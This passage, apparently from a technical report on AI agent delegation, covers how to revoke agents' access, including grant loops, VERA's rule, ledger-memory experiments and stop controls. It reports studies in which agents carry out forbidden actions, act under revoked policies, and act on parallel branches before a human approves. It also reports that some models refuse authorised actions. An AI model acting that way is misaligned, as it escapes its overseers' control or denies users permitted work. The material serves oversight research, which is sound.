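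Handling revocation and loops correctly has been hard. Reshke (2026), in *check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*, reports a series of commands that gets a loop past PostgreSQL's check and leaves grants that PostgreSQL can't restore from a backup. Borodin (2026), in *Re: check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*, thinks the diagnosis looks right but the proposed fix would block too much. Singla (2025), in *Revoke role membership does not remove cascade privileges*, describes an upgrade that failed with the loop error because an earlier revocation had left dependent grants in place.

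The ban can also get in the way of ordinary work. If a user's account automatically receives membership of any role it creates, the new role can't receive membership of the account. The PostgreSQL developer Robert Haas calls the ban "really annoying" in this case in *Re: Backward compat issue with v16 around ROLEs* (2024).

For agents, a ban on loops would stop V from asking R to look up a source if R had already asked V to check a passage. Ibrahim and Li include a less restrictive option, a limit on the length of delegation chains. But a limit of three delegations after the user's own grant would still allow the loop P → R → V → R.

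R and V could instead call each other without passing on any authority. SAGA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. If R and V had only permission to contact each other, R would lose its access as soon as the operator revoked P → R. This is probably the best choice when one agent only needs an answer from another.

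### Different reasons for revoking access

If V's grant authorises R, R keeps its access after P withdraws its own grant. Whether R should keep it depends on why P withdrew the grant.

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of a user who changes jobs within an organisation. Under System R's rule, revoking her old privileges also removes the access she gave to others, and someone has to grant it again. Programs that depend on those privileges stop working. Bertino and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of revocation that affects only the named user. But if she had abused her access, it would make sense to remove the access she gave to others as well.

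In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three independent choices. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the classification, which gives eight combinations. Suppose P revokes its grant to R, and R has a helper, H:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | *Local*: H keeps its access | *Global*: H loses it too, unless someone else supports H |
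| Dominance | *Weak*: R keeps V's grant | *Strong*: R also loses V's grant, because V's own access depends on P |
| Resilience | *Delete*: V can authorise R again tomorrow | *Negative*: a standing prohibition blocks new grants to R |

If R has only moved to another task, a local revocation is appropriate. If R has started following instructions hidden in a contract, the operator needs a strong, global revocation with a prohibition, because otherwise V might let R back in. An interface with a single "revoke" button can't handle both cases.

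Who loses access depends on exactly how revocation is defined. Cramer and Casini found a fault in Hagström's strong, global deletion. Suppose P has authorised both R and V and is about to revoke R's access, while R is about to authorise V. V keeps its access if P acts first but loses it if R acts first, even though P granted it directly. With agents that make several calls a second, nobody could predict which would happen.

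The operator can also use a prohibition to suspend an agent temporarily. In the model of Bertino and colleagues, a prohibition blocks existing grants without deleting them, so they work again when the operator lifts it. She could suspend V during an investigation without rebuilding its access afterwards.

Access becomes hard to compute when agents can prohibit it and agents earlier in a delegation chain take precedence. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues point out in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that under Hagström's definition, an agent could get access even if every chain leading to it contained someone who had prohibited that access. They prove that under a definition that avoids this flaw, deciding whether an agent has access is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly when there are many agents.

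The problem becomes manageable if the system limits the length of chains or arranges the principals in a tree. A tree doesn't work for R and V because each has two grantors. An agent platform could let only the operator issue prohibitions and have those prohibitions override every grant. A program could then delete the prohibited agents from the graph and run the usual search.

### VERA's rule

VERA, the system whose budget for operations after a withdrawal appeared earlier, applies the weak, global form to agents. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent needs only one chain of live grants from a root. If *G* is the record of grants and *E* is the set the operator revokes, the agents that lose access are

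lost(*E*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *E*),

where reach means everything that a search from the roots can find. A program runs the search with and without the revoked grants and compares the results.

When *E* contains a single grant *e*, an agent loses access exactly when every path from a root to the agent uses *e*. The proof is short:

- If an agent loses access, the search could reach it before the revocation but not afterwards. No path that avoids *e* can exist, because it would still work.
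- If every path uses *e*, removing *e* breaks all of them, so the agent loses access.

The same argument works for several grants if every path uses at least one of them, whether or not the graph has loops. A path that goes round a loop still has to enter the loop somewhere, and once the operator revokes both P → R and P → V, no path can enter it.

Simpler rules can fail in two ways. *Over-revocation* removes access that another path still supports. For example, a rule that revokes the recipient and everything below it would remove both R and V when the operator revokes P → R, although P → V is still live. *Under-revocation* leaves access that should have been removed. Suppose P was R's only grantor, and R had hired a translation agent at another company. If the operator's software could track only her own company's agents, it would revoke R but leave the translator authorised.

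The formula determines which agents lose access but not what happens to the grants between them. After the operator revokes both of P's grants, R → V and V → R may remain in the record. If P later authorises V for a different job, V → R takes effect again, and R regains access that nobody meant to give it. Choi and colleagues distinguish systems that keep such grants from those that delete any grant made by an agent no longer connected to the root, which is safer, especially when grants form loops.

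### Revoking several grants at once

An operator who closes a job or responds to a stolen key may revoke many grants together. Software might calculate separately who loses access from each revocation, then combine the lists. In the contract job, this gives the wrong answer:

| Calculation | Agents lost |
|---|---|
| P → R alone | None |
| P → V alone | None |
| The two lists combined | None |
| Both grants together | R and V |

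The mistake can also happen without a loop. In an example from Liu and colleagues, agent C has grants from both A and B. If only one grant is revoked, C still has the other, so the list of agents that lose access is empty whichever grant it is. If both are revoked, C loses access.

Revoking the grants one after the other works, as long as the program updates the record each time:

lost(*a* and *b* from *G*) = lost(*a* from *G*) ∪ lost(*b* from *G* − *a*).

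After the first revocation removes P → R, only V supports R in the record, so the search for the second revocation finds that both agents lose access. The error comes from calculating both revocations against the old record, which could easily happen if two parts of a program handle them at the same time.

To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs, each with 80 agents, many of which had several grantors. They tested 39,991 batches of two to four grants, all made to agents with several grantors. On average across the graphs, combining the separate lists missed at least one agent in 21.25% of batches. The most agents missed in a single batch was five, and the average was 0.24.

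These batches deliberately included the grants most likely to cause the error, so the percentage doesn't show how often it happens in practice. In published agent software, Liu and colleagues found it in 8 of 33 pairs of grants that gave an agent alternative support. That sample is too small to establish a rate, but the correct calculation takes only two searches, so there's little reason to accept the error.

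### Tests on agent workflows

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. They ran 25 combinations of a workflow and an input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces. They converted the calls in these traces into 2,000 signed delegations, then replayed the withdrawal of a grant 1,960 times under different rules:

| Rule | Withdrawals with the correct result | Type of error |
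|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Revoke the recipient and everything below it | 35.7% | Removes agents that have other support |
| Revoke only within the grantor's company | 49.0% | Misses agents at other companies |

VERA's score is perfect by definition because its formula also defines the correct result, so the other scores are more informative. The company-only rule missed agents in all 880 cases where someone outside the company should have lost access.

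The 500 traces are also much weaker evidence than they sound, because the repeats mostly test whether the software gives the same result each time. Liu and colleagues therefore base their claims about the shape of workflows on the 25 combinations. Eighteen of these come from one customer-support design with different settings. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with several grantors, and eight shared an agent between companies. On average across the combinations, subtree revocation removed too much access for 46.9% of grants (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

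Liu and colleagues also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had several incoming arrows. They replayed revocations on only 18 graphs because the other 29 contained cycles. Subtree revocation and VERA gave different results for 54.9% of the arrows in those 18 graphs, so the problem isn't limited to workflows that the researchers designed.

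The 29 cycles, however, are loops in the order of steps, not in delegation. An arrow in these graphs means that one step can follow another, as when a reviewing step sends a draft back to a writing step. Both steps may run with the same access, and neither has to authorise the other. The count shows that developers often build workflows that return to earlier steps. Many of these cycles would become delegation loops on a platform that recorded each handoff as a grant, but there might be none on a platform that recorded only which steps had been in contact.

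### Unrolling a loop

VERA requires an acyclic record. When agents call each other repeatedly, it records each call as a new event instead of adding an arrow back to an existing agent. Liu and colleagues call the successive stages of a recurring workflow *epochs*. The contract job might produce these entries:

| Call | New entry |
|---|---|
| P calls R | R₁ |
| R₁ calls V for a check | V₁ |
| P calls V | V₂ |
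| V₂ calls R for a source | R₂ |

If the operator revokes the grant behind the first call, R₁ and V₁ lose their authority, while V₂ and R₂ continue. V stops checking R's passage but still mails the summary. In the record with a loop, the same revocation affected no agent. Unrolling the loop lets the operator end one piece of work without ending everything an agent does, and it shows which call led to which.

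But the record now grows with every call. If R and V send each other 1,000 messages each, the record gains about 2,000 entries, whereas the looped record needs only two arrows. Software also has to identify which earlier call caused each new one, which may be unclear if R is working on requests from both P and V when it calls V again.

The services may not be able to enforce the distinction either. R uses the same token, D, for all its work, so the document store can't refuse R₁ and accept R₂. R would need a separate token for each call. Liu and colleagues left the 29 cyclic graphs out of their replay instead of unrolling them, so the replay doesn't show how well the method works on cyclic graphs.

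An operator who only wants to know whether R still has access can keep the loop and run the two searches. If she needs to stop particular pieces of work, she should unroll the loop, but only for jobs where the extra records are worth keeping.

### When one grantor isn't enough

VERA's rule doesn't apply if access requires several approvals. For example, a payment agent might need permission from both the finance team and the project's owner. If the owner withdraws permission, the agent should lose access even though a path from the finance team still exists.

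Zhu and Wang use a representation that covers these cases. For each agent's access, they record the smallest sets of roots that are sufficient to support it. With three possible roots, Alice, Bob and Carol, the sets are:

| Rule | Sufficient sets | After Alice withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | {Alice}, {Bob}, {Carol} | Bob or Carol can support it |
| All three | {Alice, Bob, Carol} | Access ends |
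| Any two | {Alice, Bob}, {Alice, Carol}, {Bob, Carol} | Bob and Carol can support it together |

To revoke Alice's support, a program deletes every set that contains her. If another set remains, the access can continue, but Zhu and Wang require the system to record a switch to that set. Otherwise, work that Alice authorised might continue just because Bob had authorised the same agent for something else.

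The number of sets can grow quickly. A rule that requires any 5 of 10 roots has 252 sets, so storing the rule and counting the approvals still live would be more practical.

Recording roots also shows when approvals aren't independent. Suppose V needs approval from two planners, and Alice started both. Counting grantors gives two, but both approvals depend on Alice alone. If the rule is meant to involve two people, it should count roots.

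Loops cause a different problem when an agent needs *all* its grantors to have access. R would need P and V, while V would need P and R. A search from the user authorises P but not R or V, because each has to wait for the other. If the program instead starts by assuming that every agent has access, then removes any that lack a required grantor, R and V both keep access, so the two methods disagree even before anyone revokes a grant.

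It's safer for the program to start from the user and authorise any agent that has enough approvals from agents already authorised, repeating until nothing changes. Comparing the results from before and after a revocation shows which agents lose access. This works whether the rule requires approval from one grantor, all of them, or *k* of *n*. To let R and V start work under an all-grantor rule, the operator would have to require only approvals from outside the loop.

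### Loops that cross companies

Suppose the user's company runs P and R, and another company runs V. The user's company revokes P → R and P → V, but R still has a grant from V, and V still has one from R. If each company counts only the grants to its own agents, R and V both keep their access, even though both companies' records are accurate. A ban on loops wouldn't help much, because neither company can see the whole loop when it approves a new grant.

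One solution is for each grant to carry its full chain. V's grant to R would then show that V's authority came from P. The user's company could see that the chain includes P → V, which it has revoked, and refuse the grant. Prakash's AIP tokens, described earlier, carry this kind of history in their signed blocks. But each company has to reveal to the others who authorised its agents. An agent with several chains would also have to present another one if the first failed.

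VERA lets a company check a revocation without having the whole graph. The sender divides the agents that had access into those that keep it and those that lose it, and provides evidence for each. In this example:

| Agent | Claimed result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P | Keeps access | A live path from the user |
| R | Loses access | Its incoming grants are P → R, now revoked, and V → R, from another agent that loses access |
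| V | Loses access | Its incoming grants are P → V, now revoked, and R → V, from another agent that loses access |

Any live path to R or V would have to enter the pair through a live grant from outside, and the evidence shows that there is none. Liu and colleagues mention acyclicity in their proof of this check, but the argument seems to work with loops too, because any path from the user still has to enter the group somewhere.

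A dishonest sender might leave out a live grant to make an agent look unsupported. To prevent this, the company that runs each agent signs a list of all the grants the agent has accepted. In an adversarial test, the checker rejected all 40 attempts to omit a grant. The companies also need a signed list of every agent that had access before the revocation, so that the sender can't leave out an agent. That assumes someone can compile this list, which is hard if the agents delegate work to others through protocols that hide their internal workings.

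The check is fast enough for occasional revocations. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding those that lose access took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took 464 milliseconds. But the evidence was 69% of the size of the full signed record, so the method keeps only part of the graph private. It's also correct only for revocations that the checker has received. If the message revoking P → V hasn't arrived, the checker will treat V as still supporting R.

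Expiry can limit the damage, but if R and V can renew each other's access, they can keep a loop going indefinitely with short-lived grants. The earlier rule that no new credential should outlast the one used to create it must therefore also cover grants between agents. If P's grant to V ends at 18:00, V can't authorise R beyond 18:00, and R can't use V's grant to extend V's own access. The loop then ends by 18:00 unless someone outside it renews a grant.

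Until then, the operator may not know whether the other company has acted. Zhu and Wang's protocol treats missing evidence as indeterminate and doesn't count a timeout as success. The operator should do the same with V, and in the meantime have the document store refuse requests from R that depend on V's grant.

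## What must be remembered, and whether a language model can keep the record

The search that determines who loses access needs the individual grants. An operator might prefer to keep something simpler, such as a list of who can use what today, and correct it after each revocation. Choi and colleagues use two imaginary worlds to show why this can fail. In the contract job, they could look like this:

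| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | user → P, P → V | user → P, P → V, user → V |
| Who has access now | P and V | P and V |
| Who is connected to whom | User to P and V, P to V | User to P and V, P to V |
| Who keeps access after the user revokes user → P | Nobody | V |

The list of current access is the same in both worlds, and so is the full table of connections. But V should lose its access in World A and keep it in World B, because only World B contains an independent second grant. An operator can use the list to check whether V may send mail right now, but not to work out what a revocation changes. An operator who has only the list must therefore risk revoking too much or too little.

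Existing systems differ in whether they keep this information. Choi and colleagues point out that OAuth's standard for exchanging one token for another doesn't require a lasting link between the two, so revoking the first may or may not affect the second. Vault, a program that stores and issues credentials, normally revokes a token's "child" tokens along with it.

### What the record has to preserve

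Choi and colleagues define *residual authorization state* as everything about the past that could still affect a future decision. Let *h* be the history of grants, revocations and uses so far, and *z* a possible continuation. An operation is valid if the principal performing it has access at that moment. Then

ρ(*h*) = {*z* : every operation in *h* followed by *z* is valid}.

Two histories have the same residual state if ρ is the same for both. The residual state can be much smaller than a complete log. If P authorised V and withdrew the grant an hour later, a system that only decides on future requests can discard both events, although an auditor might want to keep them.

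A program that always decides correctly needs a different internal state for each residual state. If two histories have different residual states, some continuation is valid after one and invalid after the other. A program in the same internal state after both histories would give the same answer for that continuation, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases.

In the chain of grants user → P → R → V, each principal is already connected to everyone further along. Adding any combination of the three possible shortcuts (user → R, user → V and P → V) leaves the table of connections unchanged, so the same table matches 2³ = 8 different records.

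A later revocation can reveal whether each shortcut exists. To test for P → V, the user and R withdraw any grants they have made to V, then V tries to use its access. The attempt succeeds only if P → V exists. The same test works on all eight records because P still has its own access through the chain, and withdrawing a grant that nobody made has no effect. Any two records differ in at least one shortcut, so at least one test gives different results for them.

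With *N* principals besides the root, there are *N*(*N* + 1)/2 forward connections. The chain uses *N* of these, leaving *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. At least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

residual states therefore share the same table. For *N* = 10, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. The table loses 45 bits of information, one for each shortcut.

### Storage, and what a limit on grantors costs

Without revocation, a system needs only one bit to record whether each of the *N* principals has each of the *r* rights, so the total grows in proportion to *rN*. With revocation, it may need a bit for every possible grant. Each principal could receive a right from the root or any of the *N* − 1 other principals, so the total grows in proportion to *rN*². Deleting grants made by agents that have lost access barely reduces the total in the worst case.

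An operator could save space by limiting each principal to Δ grantors for each right. The storage then grows in proportion to *rN*Δ log₂(e*N*/Δ), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 principals and 50 rights, the formulas and the proofs behind them give roughly these sizes:

| Rule | Approximate storage |
|---|---|
| No revocation | 6 kilobytes |
| Revocation, one grantor for each right | At most 62 kilobytes |
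| Revocation, any number of grantors | At most 6 megabytes |

Even the largest record is about the size of a photograph, so a company has no need to discard its grants to save storage. A limit of one grantor would also rule out World B. V would have to give up either P's grant or the user's, and it would lose access if someone later revoked the one it kept. The limit might still be worthwhile, because removing the backup grant makes revocations easier to predict.

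These results assume that anyone who has a right can also pass it on. They don't cover groups, prohibitions or rules that need several approvals.

### Missing information can't be reasoned back

An agent often works from a summary of earlier events. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how accurate its decisions can be if the summary leaves out relevant grants. Suppose each of *m* shortcuts is equally likely to exist or not, and the summary retains at most *b* bits of information about them. Someone then picks a shortcut at random and asks a question that depends on it. The probability of a wrong answer is at least

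*H*⁻¹(1 − *b*/*m*), for *b* ≤ *m*,

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, and the inverse lies between 0 and ½. With 45 shortcuts, an agent that retains nothing about them is wrong half the time. If it retains 9 bits, it is wrong at least 24% of the time, and with 22.5 bits at least 11%. Thinking for longer can't lower these limits, because it adds no information about the grants. Looking at the ledger again can.

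The experiments use pairs of episodes modelled on the two worlds. The two episodes in each pair have the same current access, later revocation and final request, but opposite correct decisions. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both episodes right, so one that always refuses would score zero despite being right in half the episodes.

Choi and colleagues gave 16 pairs to four open-weight models, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4. Given only an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long, Mistral Small got 2 pairs right and the others got none. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision, Mistral Small got 15 right and the others got all 16. When the decision was instead a fake one in the same format, unrelated to the ledger, no model got any pairs right. The high scores show that the models can follow a correct decision, but not that they can work it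 out themselves.

When GPT-5.6 had to work out the answer from the full history of events, it got 30 of 32 pairs right, and both mistakes were refusals of permitted requests. When it was given the extract instead, it got none right. The extracts for the two episodes in each pair were identical, so no amount of reasoning could have told them apart. In a separate test, Qwen3.6 used nearly 60,000 tokens reasoning about such extracts and also got none of 32 pairs right.

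### Models also err when they have the information

Models can still fail when given the full history. In another test, the four open-weight models saw every event but had to decide without writing out any reasoning. They got between 0 and 3 of 128 pairs right. In a test on different data that let them write an analysis first, Qwen and Gemma got all 32 pairs right, Ministral got 30 and Mistral Small got 10. The two tests differ in several ways, so the analysis may not explain the whole improvement.

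A harder job is to keep the record up to date. Choi and colleagues had Qwen and Gemma read 64 events in eight batches. After each batch, the model rewrote its memory, which could hold 1,024 tokens. It saw only its previous memory and the new events, and didn't know what the final question would be. A correct ledger never needed more than 833 tokens, so there was enough space. For comparison, the models also answered from the full history and from a correct ledger:

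| Model | Own memory | Full history | Correct ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 pairs | 90 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 pairs | 86 | 88 |

To find out whether errors came from the memory or the final reasoning, Choi and colleagues loaded each saved memory into ordinary software and tested it with four possible revocations. When the task depended on grants expiring, Qwen's main problem was keeping the record. Its memories passed for only 13 of 32 pairs, but it answered all 13 correctly. Gemma's memories passed for 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those correctly despite having the information it needed.

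When one revocation ended several grants, at least one of Gemma's memories in each of the 32 pairs also contained an error that prevented the software from rebuilding the ledger. For example, Gemma might keep a grant but delete the earlier one it depended on. When the software skipped the broken entries, the rest gave the right results for 31 pairs. An operator could therefore recover useful information from a faulty memory, but she would need a correct ledger to know which entries to trust.

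The models look even worse in an earlier test. After 12 updates, three of the four models produced no pair of acceptable memories out of 128, and Gemma produced one. But the test also failed memories for formatting errors or for keeping expired grants that did no harm. Under a looser standard, 64 of Gemma's pairs and 12 of Qwen's passed. These figures better reflect how much the models remembered, but they are still far too low for a company to rely on the models' memories.

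More memory helps to some extent. With four permissions to track, increasing the limit from 128 to 1,024 tokens took three of the models from producing adequate memories for none of the 32 pairs to producing them for all 32. That test didn't include later changes that required the model to delete anything from its record. Ordinary software can apply grants and revocations exactly, so there's little reason to give this job to a language model.

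### Agents that can consult a ledger

If ordinary software keeps the record, the agent can look up its access when it needs to, but it may not do so. In one of the experiments, Qwen had a tool that returned the correct decision. It got all 32 pairs right with its reasoning mode off, but only 12 with it on. With reasoning on, it used the tool in only 24 of 64 episodes. It got those 24 right and answered the rest from the extract.

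In a later version of the test, Qwen first had to choose whether to consult the ledger. With reasoning on, it chose to do so in 58 of 64 episodes and got 29 of 32 pairs right. When the software supplied the decision every time, Qwen got all 32 right. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but all three errors came from episodes in which Qwen hadn't consulted the ledger.

*Experience Rot* (2026) describes a similar result from Nakayashiki, who gave agents memories containing a rule that no longer applied. The agents rarely looked at the original record when they were allowed two checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when allowed four. An agent may therefore skip the lookup to save steps, so the software around it should make the check automatically.

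A gate, like the checkpoints described earlier, can stop a wrong decision from taking effect. In 128 episodes without one, Qwen attempted eight forbidden actions and carried out all eight. In a separate run with a gate, it again attempted eight, but the gate blocked them all. Qwen's decisions were no better with the gate, and it got no complete pairs right in either run. A gate can't help when an agent wrongly refuses to act, because there's no request to approve.

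It's hard to predict from these tests how a company's agents would perform with a real ledger. The events were artificial, and the ledger was always correct and up to date. None of the tests covered a revocation that reached the ledger late, or an agent that worked for days and had to decide when to check again. In a more varied set of tasks, a ledger tool raised the average share of requirements met from 72% to 84% for Qwen and from 57% to 77% for Gemma. Choi and colleagues call this test exploratory, and it had only 30 pairs. It suggests that a lookup tool helps outside the two-worlds puzzle, but that agents still make many mistakes with one.

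### What agents believe about their own access

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Many of those covered granting or checking permission, but almost none covered withdrawing it or letting it expire.

Even an agent's list of tools may be incomplete. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) studied a single session of a coding agent and found that the list at the start contained only 30% of the tools the agent could eventually use. Most of the missing tools may not have mattered much, because they added convenience without letting the agent do anything new. The shell mattered more, because when the researchers removed the other tools for each of ten kinds of effect, such as writing files, the agent could still produce five of the ten through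 the shell.

Agents also keep trying commands that have stopped working. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) renamed some commands partway through a task and counted how often models tried the old names. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. With a lasting memory, Qwen's figure fell to 2.05, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76. The benchmark didn't change permissions, so these figures don't measure how often agents attempt forbidden actions. An old call should fail if the agent's access has been removed, but if access that should have been removed still works, the same habit means that the agent keeps using it.

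An agent's memory can also contain an old policy. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested nine models by giving them both a revoked policy that allowed an action and the current policy that forbade it. In one scenario involving diagnostic commands, agents wrote their own short programs in 2 of 90 trials. With a guardrail that blocked dangerous shell commands but left the old policy in view, they did so in 4 of 90. These numbers are too small to compare, but there's no good reason to leave a revoked policy where an agent can read it.

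Memories can also lose the source of a permission. If V's notes contain only "send the summary to the new address", V can't tell whether the user gave that instruction or R found it on a web page. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this that changes the source while keeping the statement and the later task the same. *MasDrift* (2026) tests for a similar loss when agents hand work to each other, such as a restriction that is dropped before it reaches the agent that acts. In both cases, V can't check a permission if its notes record only that it has one.

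Agents can also underestimate their access. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, AgentBoundary, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test that could catch both kinds of error. An assistant stores a confidential file for a colleague, who then keeps her access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. The assistant should refuse her only while she lacks access. The third case is especially useful because an assistant that remembers refusing her may keep doing so after she regains access.

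## Whether revoking access stops work already under way

An agent's work can continue even after an operator has cancelled its task, revoked its token and confirmed that its process has exited. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent puts a message in a durable queue (one that keeps its messages when programs stop) and makes a reservation with a provider before the shutdown. A remote worker later picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real effect. If the reservation was a hold on a client's card, the worker could then charge the card.

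Stopping the worker too could be a mistake, because another user may have authorised it independently.

"Access revoked" can mean that services will refuse new requests, or that nothing more will happen. Most of the signals an operator sees support only the first meaning.

### What each signal proves

Zhu and Wang compare what an operator can conclude from several common signals, including these four:

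| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A cancelled task in MCP or A2A | The server accepted a request to stop | The worker finishes the job, or its sub-agents carry on |
| Process exit | One program has stopped | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and remote tasks continue |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Other tokens made from it, and requests already accepted, still work |
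| An empty queue at one provider | Nothing was waiting there at that moment | A message arrives from another provider |

Cancellation is the easiest to misread, because a cancelled task may still be running. In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running jobs, the server acknowledges a request to cancel and tries to stop the work, but the task may still finish normally. For A2A, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that if an agent supports cancelling, the caller should expect no more task updates after a cancellation. An agent that stopped sending updates but kept sending mail would fit that description. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for one A2A implementation, says more clearly that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped.

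Zhu and Wang think such a limited promise is right, because remote work may already be impossible to stop.

Zhou and Zhang point out that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. If the mail service sends V's email but its confirmation never arrives, V's software may send the email again, possibly after the user has cancelled the job.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The main tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each tool logged its effect when it happened, and a framework failed if an entry appeared after the framework had reported that the run had stopped.

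All five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a separate thread. The caller saw the run as cancelled, but the tool then completed its effect anyway. Asynchronous tools, which Python can interrupt while they wait, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools kept going, because JavaScript can't interrupt them this way. Whether cancelling works therefore depends on how the tool is written, which the operator probably doesn't know.

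The frameworks also handled deadlines differently. In LangGraph, its JavaScript version and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool could still take effect after the caller received a timeout error. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the work finished. The OpenAI SDK rejects a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt. This seems the best approach because the developer discovers the problem before the agent runs.

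Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. Five of the six frameworks can ask a person to approve an action, but all five pause only the branch of work waiting for approval. An action on a parallel branch goes ahead before the person answers, so a rejection comes too late to stop it. In live tests with four language models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these and DeepSeek's model for none. Khan chose tasks that tend to cause the problem, so the tests don't show how common it is in ordinary use. On customer-service tasks from another benchmark, models usually made changes one at a time.

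Ordinary users have also reported stop controls failing. Khan found 13 such public reports, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after its user cancelled it. None of the 13 describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it, though an operator might not notice if that happened.

Khan's solution is SoundGate, a checkpoint outside the framework that decides whether each effect may happen. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate discards any of the run's effects that are waiting for approval and refuses new ones, even from a thread that is still running. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs produced an effect during the pause, and the check added about a millisecond to each change. Like the checkpoints described earlier, it works only if every effect passes through it. An effect that it admits just before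 the cancellation may still happen.

### The last chance to prevent an effect

This gap between permission and effect is the subject of another paper. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which something can still prevent an effect the *effect frontier*. A service may report that a revocation is complete while authorised work is still on its way there. The paper therefore separates three claims that a service could make:

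- *Future-use closure* means that nobody can obtain new authorisation from the withdrawn grant.
- *Effect closure* means that work already authorised can no longer cause an effect that the application's rules forbid.
- *Quiescence* means that this work can no longer cause any effect at all.

In Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers, a write can finish after the permission for it has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after it had passed the permission check, deleted the permission, and waited until every server had applied the deletion. New requests would now fail, but when the paused request continued, Kafka still stored its message. Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka had treated the revocation as complete once all the servers had applied it. A proof based on that model could be correct and still miss the write, because the model stopped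 before the point where Kafka stored the message.

An empty queue also does not always mean that work has stopped. Santos-Grueiro cleared a queue in NATS, another messaging system, and the counters showed no stored or pending messages. But NATS had already passed one message to an application, which was still working on it. In all 30 trials, the application then published its result.

A service can close such gaps by tying a request to exactly what someone approved, checking permission again just before the effect, or waiting for requests that have already passed the check to finish. The Kafka repair uses the last method. Each write holds a lease, a marker that shows which version of the permission the write relies on. After a revocation, Kafka stops issuing leases for the old version and reports success only when all the existing ones have ended. In ten trials with this repair, no old request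 got through.

The repair reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in the test setup, although Santos-Grueiro didn't control what else was running on the machine. Unrelated writes continued while the revocation waited. These results cover one kind of write on a fixed set of servers. Santos-Grueiro chose the systems for their variety, so the paper can't show how often revocations leave such gaps in practice.

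Work can safely stay under way if it can only produce the result someone approved. When a program merges a code change through GitHub's own interface, it can specify the version that a person reviewed, and GitHub refuses the merge if the code has changed since. The MCP tool for GitHub that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a controlled run it merged a newer version. An agent limited to that tool can't solve the problem by rereading the code before merging, because someone could change it after the last reading. In a wider check of 20 operations, the agent tools kept the relevant control intact for 11, dropped it for two, weakened it for two and moved the decision elsewhere for five.

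### Stopping one job across several services

A fence at the mail service doesn't help if the work continues at another company. Zhu and Wang's protocol is an attempt to end everything that depends on one root, across all the services involved, without stopping work that others have authorised. Each grant from the root carries an *epoch*, a number that goes up when someone shuts the root's work down. To end the contract job, the protocol would:

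1. Retire the root's current epoch in a central record, which then refuses new grants under it. The same step fixes the list of services the job can reach and of messages already sent between them.
2. Find all the work that relies on the retired epoch, including credentials, sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
3. Set a *fence* at every service that can commit an effect. From then on, the service refuses any new effect that relies on the retired epoch.
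4. Account for every message between services. Each one must end in exactly one of three ways: a known piece of work accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires.
5. Move shared work to an independent grant, if it has one. The switch must happen in a single step and can't change the remaining operation or widen its effects.
6. Collect a signed report from each service and combine them into a verdict.

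The record and the fences don't take effect at the same moment. Suppose the user ends the contract job at noon, and her grants carry epoch 4:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59:58 | V puts an email in the mail service's queue | The record lists the message |
| 12:00:00 | The record retires epoch 4 | Nobody can obtain new grants under epoch 4 |
| 12:00:02 | The mail service commits to sending the email | The email goes out |
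| 12:00:05 | The mail service sets its fence | It will refuse new effects under epoch 4 |
| 12:00:06 | V tries to send another email | The mail service refuses |

The first email goes out two seconds after the user ended the job, and the protocol allows this. It requires a receipt showing that the mail service committed to the email before setting the fence. If *k* is an effect accepted under the retired epoch and *b* is that service's fence, the condition is

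*k* ≺ *b*,

where ≺ means "comes before" in the service's own log. The services' clocks therefore don't have to agree.

For the messages, the condition is

messages sent = messages on the fixed list = messages with a recorded ending.

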